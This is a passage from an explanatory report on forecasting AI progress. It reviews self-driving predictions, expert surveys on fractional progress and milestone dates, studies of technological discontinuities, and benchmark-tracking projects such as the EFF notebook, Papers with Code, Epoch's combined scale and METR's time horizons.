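- hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared on faster roads
- collisions and miles driven, including miles in commercial service

Police can also issue notices for traffic violations, which companies must pass on to the state.

These measures depend less on a test driver's caution, and some of them apply to driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so the old disengagement reports would not have included this kind of failure. Data collection under the new measures has barely begun, and forecasters will need several years of data before they can fit a trend.

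### Errors of timing and errors of feasibility

Brin was wrong mainly about timing. Members of the public could ride in a driverless car three years after his date, though only in one area. Cruise's service also opened about three years later than General Motors had forecast, but General Motors' business plan failed. Ford's target of a taxi without a steering wheel was technically possible, since Zoox began carrying the public in such a vehicle in Las Vegas in 2025, but Ford had stopped trying by then.

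Tesla was wrong about feasibility as well as timing. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In January 2025 Musk said the company would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for the feature. Urmson and Zimmer made broader forecasts, which required self-driving cars to become common almost everywhere. That did not happen by the dates they gave, and it is still unclear how many more years it will take.

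Some sceptics also misjudged what was feasible. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program, because they found it difficult to imagine rules that could reproduce what a driver does. Google's cars were driving on public roads within about five years, partly because engineers trained systems on examples instead of writing every rule.

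## Experts' estimates of how far their subfields had come

Researchers had no rating or error rate for many parts of AI, such as reasoning by analogy or representing knowledge. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson proposed asking experts for the missing number. Fractional progress is an expert's estimate of the share of the distance to human level that a field has covered. If the field keeps the same pace, the rest is division:

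total years = years elapsed / share covered

years remaining = total years − years elapsed

Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, later presented at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Afterwards, in *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years his old area had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level abilities, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

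A subfield that covers 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years needs 20 / 0.10 = 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5 per cent needs 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Subtracting the 20 years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

### About fifteen informal answers

Hanson kept asking the question at conferences and after talks until 2017. The table takes the answers he collected from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* and adds the total time each one implies.

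| Year | Expert | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None | 400 years |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 200 years |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | | Over 2,000 years |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | | 100 years |
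| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 2,000 years |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 400 years |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 200 years |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | | 400 years |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 400 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 200 years |
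| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 400 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | | Over 4,000 years |

Two answers do not fit the division. Boi Faltings and Kautz both said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which find values that meet a set of conditions, had already been at or past human level twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie and Faltings but described the change in words. He said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, while answering deeper questions still had far to go.

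When the estimated shares are this small, slight differences of opinion move the projected date by a century or more. Cardie and Kautz both judged language, and their answers of 20 and 10 per cent imply totals of 100 and 200 years, though neither had a scale to measure the difference.

Hanson asked experts to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. He wanted to avoid the selection bias of defining fields in hindsight, when one can always pick out areas of great progress. Few surveys take this sensible precaution. Each expert still has to imagine what human level would look like in the field, and the method leaves out any field that did not exist at the start but turned out to matter.

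The answers about pace changed over the five years. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. Kelley saw it only in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five. A twenty-year average would hide such a recent change. If half of Kautz's 10 per cent had come in the last five years, for example, language would have progressed by 1 per cent a year, and at that rate the remaining 90 per cent would take 90 years instead of 180.

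### Shorter dates from the 2016 survey

Katja Grace and her colleagues put a similar question to a larger group in 2016. They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Each respondent received a random subset of the questions. For the question on fractional progress, they asked people how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to "roughly human level abilities" it had covered in that time, then whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of the period (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

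AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI stands for human-level AI) turned both sets of answers into years remaining from 2020:

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 10 or more years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
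| Judged machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Judged a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 |

The figure of 372 is less precise than it looks. It comes from a single answer in 2012, which put progress over the previous 20 years at 5 per cent. That rate implies 400 years in total, and subtracting the 20 years already spent and the 8 years to 2020 leaves 372. An answer of 10 per cent would have given 172. The last two rows also need some caution, since they add up to 139 answers although the calculation used answers from only 107 people.

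Much of the gap between 372 and 36 is associated with respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and the 2016 respondents with that much experience had a median of 142. But there were only eight of them, so the true median for such researchers could lie almost anywhere between their second-lowest and second-highest answers.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Progress may have sped up recently, so people who joined late saw mostly the fast part. Sixty-seven per cent of the 2016 respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, which supports this explanation. Newer researchers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

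The arithmetic itself could produce the same pattern. Suppose that everyone says 15 per cent, however long they have been in the field:

- 5 years in the field: 5 / 0.15 − 5 − 4 = 24 years from 2020
- 25 years in the field: 25 / 0.15 − 25 − 4 = 138 years from 2020

These are almost exactly the medians for the least and most experienced groups. People may well choose a small round percentage without adjusting it much for the length of their career, in which case the method mostly measures career length. The survey contains some evidence for this, since seniority did not predict the answer when Grace and colleagues asked directly for the date of human-level AI.

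The subfields also differed. Hanson's list includes analogy and knowledge representation, which no 2016 respondent named, and a survey of machine learning authors could easily miss slow-moving fields outside machine learning. AI Impacts also dropped four answers of 100 per cent or more from the 2016 data, because it was interested in fields that still had progress to make.

Both calculations assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thinks it would take longer, because a broadly capable machine would need human-level abilities in most subfields. It could also take less time, since a machine that reached human level in only a few important subfields might already count as human-level AI.

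The 2016 median of 36 years happens to match the estimate respondents gave when asked directly. The question was how many years it would be until there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years, which is 36 years when counted from 2020. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same people gave very different dates when the question was worded differently.

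### The computing that 372 years would require

A straight-line forecast assumes that the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty. In the two decades before Hanson's survey, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Mark Xu, in a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, worked out what would happen if such growth lasted for 372 years. They let the budget of the largest training run grow with the world economy, at 3.5 per cent a year, and let the price of computation fall tenfold every 7.7 years:

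growth in budget = 1.035^372, or more than 10^5

growth in computation per dollar = 10^(372 / 7.7), or about 10^48

Together these give about 10^53 times as much computation as the largest training run of 2020. Xu and Shulman knew that this exceeds physical limits. They argued that an estimate requiring it must contain a mistake, because it is also far more computation than evolution needed to produce human intelligence. The figure would have been even larger if they had included the rapid growth in spending on AI.

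They argue that experts measure progress on the wrong scale. Suppose someone invests $1 at 10 per cent a year and wants $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. After 217 years the investor has $1 billion, a tenth of the goal. Only 24 years remain, but a straight-line extrapolation from that point gives a total of about 2,170 years, nine times the true figure. Growing $1 to $10 billion takes ten multiplications by ten, and the first is complete after 24 years, when the investor has $10. An investor who measures progress this way multiplies 24 years by ten and gets about the right total.

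If researchers' sense of progress behaves like the dollar balance, the final part of the distance will go by much faster than the first. Take a field that covered 5 per cent in its first twenty years while its pace doubled every ten. The share it has covered after t years is:

share = (2^(t/10) − 1) / 60

It reaches 100 per cent after about 59 years, which leaves 39 years to go instead of 380. Xu and Shulman find the same pattern in biology. People would probably judge a machine as able as a chimpanzee to be much less than 90 per cent of the way to human level. But chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 per cent of evolutionary history, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours.

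But progress in such a field visibly accelerates. In the example, the field covers 1.7 per cent in its first decade and 3.3 per cent in its second. Hanson and his early respondents reported no acceleration, although their computers had been improving exponentially throughout. Taken at face value, their answers mean that exponential growth in computing produced steady progress, much as it did in chess. The reports of acceleration from 2014 onwards, including those of two-thirds of the 2016 respondents, fit Xu and Shulman's account better.

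Hanson seems to accept the premise that they consider absurd. He has suggested that progress in algorithms also depends on hardware, because better hardware lets researchers explore more ideas for algorithms. He also restates his estimate in terms of economic growth. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, three centuries contain twenty doublings. If computer emulations of human brains arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the other ten doublings would take only ten months. On this view, the 200 to 400 years measure how much economic growth AI requires, and the calendar date depends on how fast the economy grows.

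A defender of the long estimate could also reply that computing power was never the obstacle, and that 10^53 times more of it may go unused if nobody knows how to build a human-level machine. Evolution is a partial answer, since it produced intelligence without anyone understanding how. With enough computing power, researchers might be able to repeat that search, though they would still need an environment to run it in.

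The 2016 respondents evidently thought that hardware mattered a lot. AI Impacts asked them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold over the past decade instead of 20-fold, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median of 64 answers was that AI would have made 50 per cent less progress. The median was the same for a decade with half as much progress in algorithms. It is therefore hard to extend their rate of progress for centuries without asking where the hardware would come from.

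The objection is strong against the estimate of 372 years, because physical limits would stop the growth in computing long before 2392. Progress would then slow down unless it had already reached human level. The objection is weaker against the survey's 142 years, which on the same assumptions requires a training run of about 10^43 operations, a figure Xu and Shulman call more arguable but still extremely high. The 36-year median requires only about 10^5 times more computation than in 2020. They criticize the estimates of a few decades by arguing that the recent growth in spending, which had raised the computation in the largest runs about tenfold a year, could not last for thirty years.

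### Checking Hanson's answers against later progress

Nobody can score these answers strictly, because they included no test for checking them. A commenter in a 2023 forum discussion still reviewed the oldest ones and judged the method's predictions terrible.

Mitchell's research on analogy used puzzles about strings of letters, such as what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab". The commenter tried ten such puzzles on one of OpenAI's language models, which got one wrong. The straight-line method implies that the field should have moved from 5 per cent of the way in 2012 to less than 8 per cent in 2023. Ten puzzles are a small sample, and a model trained on much of the internet may have seen similar ones. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell reported that GPT models did much worse when the puzzles used a rearranged alphabet, while people still did well. The results therefore show fast progress on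 one well-known test of analogy, but not that models reason by analogy as people do.

The result is clearer for language. Cardie's estimate of 20 per cent in twenty years implies another 10 per cent between 2013 and 2023. The commenter thought the field had progressed by far more than another 20 per cent in that time, because it had become difficult to find a language task on which models did worse than people. That goes a little too far, given the remaining gaps in translation, but progress with large language models seems to have been greater than 10 per cent.

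Other answers are hard to score. The commenter thought that robotic grasping had advanced by more than 10 per cent of the way in ten years, compared with Dollar's estimate of less than 1 per cent in twenty, but offered no measurement. Meese studies vision in people, so his estimate of 5 per cent may have referred to understanding human vision rather than building machines that see. Where later progress can be judged, it was faster than the straight-line forecast. However, the commenter was already a critic of the method and chose the tests after the event.

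### The 2016 survey's dated milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. Each respondent saw four tasks at random. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and the other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three estimates for a task and averaging the curves.

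The wording of the question affected the answers. People asked how many years it would be until there was an even chance that AI could compose a Top 40 song gave a median of 10, while those asked for the chance of this within 10 years said 27.5 per cent.

Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts after six and a half years, using only the answers given in years (Levermore 2023). He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023; the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been about 0.27 if their dates had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

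| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 8 | 4 |
| Less than 50% | 24 | 6 |

The experts were about right on the overall pace but less accurate about which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same chance, 9 in 32, would have scored 0.216, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to them, because he rounded each probability down to the nearest one they had stated. His judgements about which milestones had been reached were also partly subjective. He gave a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 15 milestones reached, and changing his mind about two moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

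The next table gives the survey's combined 50 per cent dates for some of the milestones, Levermore's verdicts, and how the forecasts look in 2026.

| Milestone | 50% date | Reached by February 2023? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Angry Birds | 2019 | No | Late |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes | About on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | No | Late |
| Transcribe speech with accents and noise | 2024 | Yes | Early |
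| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | No | Probably about on time |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | No | Ambiguous |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | No | Probably early |
| Win at Go after as few games as a human champion | 2034 | No | Open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam contest | 2050 | No | Probably about 25 years early |

Levermore's cut-off came a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, an online discussion of his results, he declined to count that model, although its capabilities seemed to have been fully developed by February. The translation milestone covers most types of text and most popular languages but doesn't require rare languages or professional quality, so the language models of 2023 and 2024 probably met it close to the forecast date. The essay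 milestone was very likely met at about the same time, some three years earlier than forecast.

The Atari milestone is ambiguous because it refers to "all" Atari games. In March 2020 DeepMind reported that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. If only those games count, the milestone was reached about five years early. But the console had hundreds of other games, and Levermore did not count the milestone as reached.

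The Go milestone limited the number of training games a program could use. Respondents who answered in years gave a median of 8.5 years, a period that ended in late 2024, apparently without any program winning under that limit. Those who answered in probabilities gave only a 10 per cent chance within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty. The combined date is 2034. Labs had little reason to try once they could easily generate millions of games, so the absence of such a program is weak evidence about whether one was feasible.

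The largest error was probably in mathematics. Respondents expected it to take almost 34 years for AI to have an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The model took the exam after the contest and used a great deal of computing, and the company published the result itself. Even if the result is discounted somewhat for these reasons, the forecast was far too late.

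Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Among games, the experts were most confident about poker and then Angry Birds, but by February 2023 programs had still not beaten the best human Angry Birds players.

### Later rounds of the survey

Other teams and AI Impacts repeated the survey with new samples. The table takes respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and dates from the separate reports. In all the AI Impacts rounds, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could do the same for every occupation.

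| Survey taken in | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2019 figure comes from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who asked about an easier standard, in which machines do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. An easier standard should have produced an earlier date, so a date of 2060 suggests that experts had not become more optimistic since 2016. The team also resurveyed the original respondents. Among the 49 whose answers it could match, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a group this small could have shifted that far by chance.

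Forecasts for specific tasks did change. Respondents in 2016 expected a machine to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and those in 2019 expected it by 2034. Researchers had apparently noticed the progress in language processing without changing their view of the larger goal.

The estimated date for the larger goal changed most after 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the goal 37 years away, only two calendar years earlier than the 2016 estimate. The next survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), took place in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and its estimate was twelve years earlier. The most recent round moved the date another five years earlier. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, the time remaining fell from 45 years in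 2016 to 18 in 2024.

The 2024 survey had a response rate of 10 per cent. Its organisers think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey sampled from. They published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers.

The two right-hand columns of the table are also inconsistent. If a machine can do every task better than people, it can also do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2024, respondents put it 56 years later. The estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only 19 years between 2016 and 2024, so the choice of question still affects the answer more than eight years of news about AI.

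In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and gave 2050 as the year if that happens. The definition excludes physical work but requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date is not comparable with the 2042 of the researchers' survey, because it also depends on when most of the panel would be persuaded.

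## Projects that tracked AI progress in the 2010s

Many of the scores and dates in earlier sections come from projects that gathered results from across AI. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, compiled histories of technologies and surveyed researchers. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opened a public notebook of benchmark results, and Stanford University published the first AI Index, an annual report on the field. Papers with Code, a website that started in 2018, linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked their results.

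AI Impacts worked most directly on forecasts. It asked researchers for dates and calculated the dates that their other answers implied. The other three projects mainly supplied records that a forecaster could extrapolate from.

### AI Impacts' study of jumps

AI Impacts studied how often progress in other technologies had suddenly jumped ahead of its trend, as a starting point for judging how likely this was in AI. Its researchers looked for technologies where this might have happened, chose a measure for each, and compared every new record with the value expected from the earlier trend.

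As in its chess case study, AI Impacts measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It called a jump "large" if that number was at least 100, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record was well outside any plausible continuation of it.

As with AlexNet, the size of a jump depends on the curve. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. On a straight line through the earlier figures, that jump is worth 3 million years. On an exponential that doubles every 500 years, it is worth:

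500 × log₂(4,500 / 2) = about 5,600 years

AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years. The jump is large by all three figures, but the choice of curve can also change whether a jump counts as large. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that those warships had actually followed.

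The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. One event could cause jumps in several trends, so the table counts both.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Robust jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 16 | 12 |

The 12 of 38 trends in AI Impacts (2019) amount to 32 per cent, which is far too high as an estimate for technology in general because the project had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies that had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If closer study confirmed a third of those jumps as large and robust, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. The one-third is a guess, and even 8 per cent may be too high.

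Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and ImageNet, had a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

Knowing what caused the jumps may help forecasters more than knowing how often they happened. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. In 1919 one crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Forecasters could have expected this jump if they had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes as well as crossing times. Before AlexNet, results on small images gave a similar warning.

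Other jumps came from a change in what people wanted to build. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, while the previous record AI Impacts found was about 1 mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. Computer Go was in a similar position before Google devoted a large team and a lot of hardware to it.

She also found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore be ready to abandon the old slope, as forecasters of ImageNet scores needed to do after 2012.

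### One entry in the EFF notebook

EFF started its notebook because no good single source collected the best results on well-defined machine learning tasks. It wanted to know which kinds of AI raised legal, political and safety questions that needed its attention. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser merged existing collections, including Grace's 2013 survey and the Swedish chess ratings, and searched research papers to fill the gaps.

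They organised the data in levels. A problem is an ability, a metric is one way to measure it, and a measurement is the score of a particular system on a particular date. The ImageNet entry looks like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | Image classification |
| Metric | ImageNet image recognition, scored by error rate |
| Earliest measurement | 31 August 2010, NEC and the University of Illinois, 28.191% |
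| Latest measurement | 21 July 2017, SE-ResNet152, 2.251% |

Some metrics also had a target, which the notebook drew on the graph. Eckersley and Nasser put human performance in recognising instrumental music at 99 per cent. They cited Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people need 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character to predict text, where a lower figure means better prediction. Later estimates were around 1.3 or higher, depending on the text. A forecaster could therefore get very different dates for human-level prediction from the same machine scores.

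The natural target for ImageNet is Karpathy's error rate of 5.1 per cent, which a system first beat in February 2015 with 4.94 per cent. In a saved copy of their notebook, Eckersley and Nasser omit that result. They list 4.58 per cent from April 2015 but label it "withdrawn", because the Chinese company Baidu had tested its system on the contest's server more often than the rules allowed. The first valid result below 5.1 per cent in the ImageNet entry is therefore from December 2015, ten months too late. The entry also gives 7.4 per cent as the 2014 result, although GoogLeNet won that year with 6.7 per cent.

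Eckersley and Nasser also tagged problems by whether most capable people could solve them, only the best people or organisations could, or nobody could yet. Some problems, such as learning an important fact from a single example, had no metric. Listing them was a useful reminder of how much of AI the available benchmarks left out. One metric was whether a single system could solve every other solved problem in the notebook, and nobody had built such a system.

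The notebook contained no forecasts. Eckersley and Nasser said that they did not know when artificial general intelligence would arrive and that the project was not meant to answer that question.

### The AI Index and Papers with Code

The AI Index began as part of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. Its steering committee came from Stanford, MIT, OpenAI and the research institute SRI International, according to MIT IDE's *AI Experts Launch Data Index, Report* (2017). The committee wanted to inform public discussion with data, so it chose a much wider range of measures than EFF did.

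Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) divided its measures into groups. Some counted activity, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups, and others recorded how well systems performed. An experimental "AI Vibrancy Index" combined academic and commercial trends into one number to measure how lively the field was. This number is a poor guide to what machines can do, since investment can rise while error rates stay flat. The report also listed areas in which machines were approaching human performance and discussed why comparing machines with humans is difficult. It did not use the trends to predict when future progress would occur.

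Papers with Code covered far more benchmarks. Authors and readers could submit results from papers, and the site ranked them for each task and data set. Its developers also wrote software to extract results from the tables in papers. This approach took little effort to build a broad record, but it depended on contributors to enter scores correctly and to notice when two scores were not comparable.

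Shared rankings also exposed weak comparisons within papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected results for systems that learn from networks, such as web pages and the links between them. Many papers report results on a small data set called Cornell. In 57.3 per cent of them, all the more elaborate methods scored below the best known result for a plain neural network. A reader who relied on the papers' own comparisons could easily have mistaken these methods for progress.

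### Recording data, computation and labour

The EFF notebook did not track the speed or efficiency of training, although Eckersley and Nasser said they would have liked to. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018) that a score is misleading when reported without the resources used to achieve it. They wanted researchers to report the data, computation, hardware, software, development time, expert knowledge and human supervision each result required.

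A developer may pay to train a system once, while users pay each time they run it. If a person must label data or adjust settings for every new task, each task adds labour costs. A system that handles many tasks can spread its costs over all of them.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used Atari programs and the successors of AlphaGo as case studies. The two Atari programs that complicated Brundage's forecasts illustrate the point well. Dan Horgan and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) reported these figures when they introduced Ape-X:

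| Program | Median score | Frames of play per game | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 200 million | 10 days | 1 graphics chip |
| Ape-X | 434% | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 1 graphics chip and 376 processor cores |

Ape-X scored almost twice as high in half the time, but it needed 114 times as much play. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed counting a new system as progress if no earlier system could match its combination of performance and resource use. By this standard, a program that reached 223 per cent after only 20 million frames on the same hardware would be an advance, even though it would not set a record score.

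Brundage was one of the co-authors, and recording costs would have prevented the ambiguity in his own Atari forecasts.

A record with many dimensions has no single trend line to extend. A forecaster can create one by fixing a budget, for example by tracking the best score after 200 million frames. Another option is to convert all the costs into money. Either way, some data is still missing, because companies often keep their computing budgets private and few teams count the hours they spend adjusting a system.

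### What lasted

| Project | What it collected | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Technology histories, surveys of researchers | Published a new survey in September 2026, but last substantially updated its main page on jumps in 2020 |
| EFF notebook | Benchmark results and human targets | In archive, with no updates since 2017 |
| AI Index | Performance, research, investment, policy and more | Ninth edition appeared in 2026 |
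| Papers with Code | Papers, code and leaderboards | Original site closed in 2025, and a new version is in development |

The notebook needed constant work, but few people maintained it. When users asked why a data set was missing, Eckersley and Nasser answered that there were "a tiny number of us" and invited them to add it. They hoped a community would take over, but none did.

As with NIST's speech tests, gaps in the record can look like a slowdown. In the saved copy of the notebook, the best accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 images stays at 96.5 per cent from February 2015 onwards. Xavier Gastaldi had reported 97.1 per cent by May 2017, but nobody had added his result to the notebook.

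Papers with Code had a large community when it joined Facebook's AI group in 2019, promising to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". It closed in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) concludes that a widely used service can disappear when maintaining it no longer suits its owner's priorities. In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter who claimed to have arranged the purchase and managed the team said that the company had let the site "rot". The commenter's identity is unconfirmed, but this account agrees with the paper's conclusion.

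López-Moreno and colleagues write that some of the lost information cannot be fully recovered, including old benchmark tables and links that third parties had contributed. Coursera's *Papers With Code* describes two surviving archives, one of which includes evaluation tables. Much of the record up to July 2025 therefore still exists, but neither archive includes later results.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became the official successor to Papers with Code. Its leaderboards include only models that are publicly available on its site and work with its evaluation software, so they exclude many results that Papers with Code would have listed. Niels (2026), one of the company's engineers, has started to rebuild the original service. He uses AI agents to read papers and create leaderboards, and checks the results himself. He began with papers he already knew to be important, so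 coverage is still limited.

Collecting results automatically takes less work, but the results may still not be comparable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* warns that its software may merge results from different testing procedures, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are compatible. The software requires results to use the same metric, flags outliers and lets people exclude results by hand. These checks would not reliably catch a small difference in procedure, such as the one that shifted BLEU scores by more than a point.

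The AI Index probably lasted because it has a university institute behind it and does not depend on any one test. Its figures on investment and conference attendance can be compared from year to year even when benchmarks change. Its scope has also grown, and in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), technical performance fills only about a seventh of the pages before the appendix, alongside chapters on medicine, education and public opinion. The introduction lists evaluation methods among the things struggling to keep up with AI.

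Tests also stopped being useful once systems had nearly perfect scores. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the lowest error rate in the notebook fell from 0.23 per cent in June 2012 to 0.21 per cent a year later, a difference of two images out of the 10,000 in the test set. None of the results listed for the next two years was better. Researchers had to move to harder tests, and each change interrupted the record of progress.

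The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversation programs, used new questions each time, so its scores were not comparable across years. Eckersley and Nasser proposed also giving each year's questions to the best programs from earlier years. Those programs would then have scores on both the old and new questions, which could make results from different years comparable.

### Epoch AI's joined scale

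Anson Ho and colleagues apply this idea to many benchmarks at once in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind Epoch AI's combined scale. They give each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and choose the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This is essentially the Elo formula with a test in place of the opponent. Suppose two tests both have a steepness of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Three invented systems then get these positions:

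| System | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 88% | 4 |

A and C have no test in common, but B has scores on both tests, which place the hard test at a difficulty of 2. C is therefore as far above B as B is above A. Ho and colleagues can fit the scale without assuming anything about how capability grows over time, and then look for a trend.

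This method addresses the gaps in the record of progress that appeared whenever researchers moved to a harder test. Speech researchers could have used it to link NIST's tests of read speech, broadcasts and telephone calls if enough systems had been tested on more than one of them.

But scores from different procedures still cause errors, which spread through the links to other estimates. If a more generous procedure had given B 60 per cent on the hard test, the test's estimated difficulty would fall to 1.6, and C's estimated capability would fall to 3.6 even though C's own score had not changed. Capability estimates are particularly sensitive to scores near the ceiling. At a steepness of 1, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent adds as much capability as a rise from 50 to 67, so a few wrong labels can noticeably distort the estimate.

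A single number also cannot show that a system is strong in mathematics but weak in rare languages, and the score depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. The scale has no built-in human baseline either. A forecaster can extend the trend to predict a score, but still has to work out what a machine with that score could do.

### METR's time horizons

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR built the human comparison into the unit itself. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in March 2025, they assembled 170 tasks, mostly related to software. They measured or estimated how long each would take a skilled person, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

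chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and H is the system's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. With H = 60 minutes and b = 0.6, a system would complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80 per cent success would be about 12 minutes, so a forecaster has to specify the success rate required.

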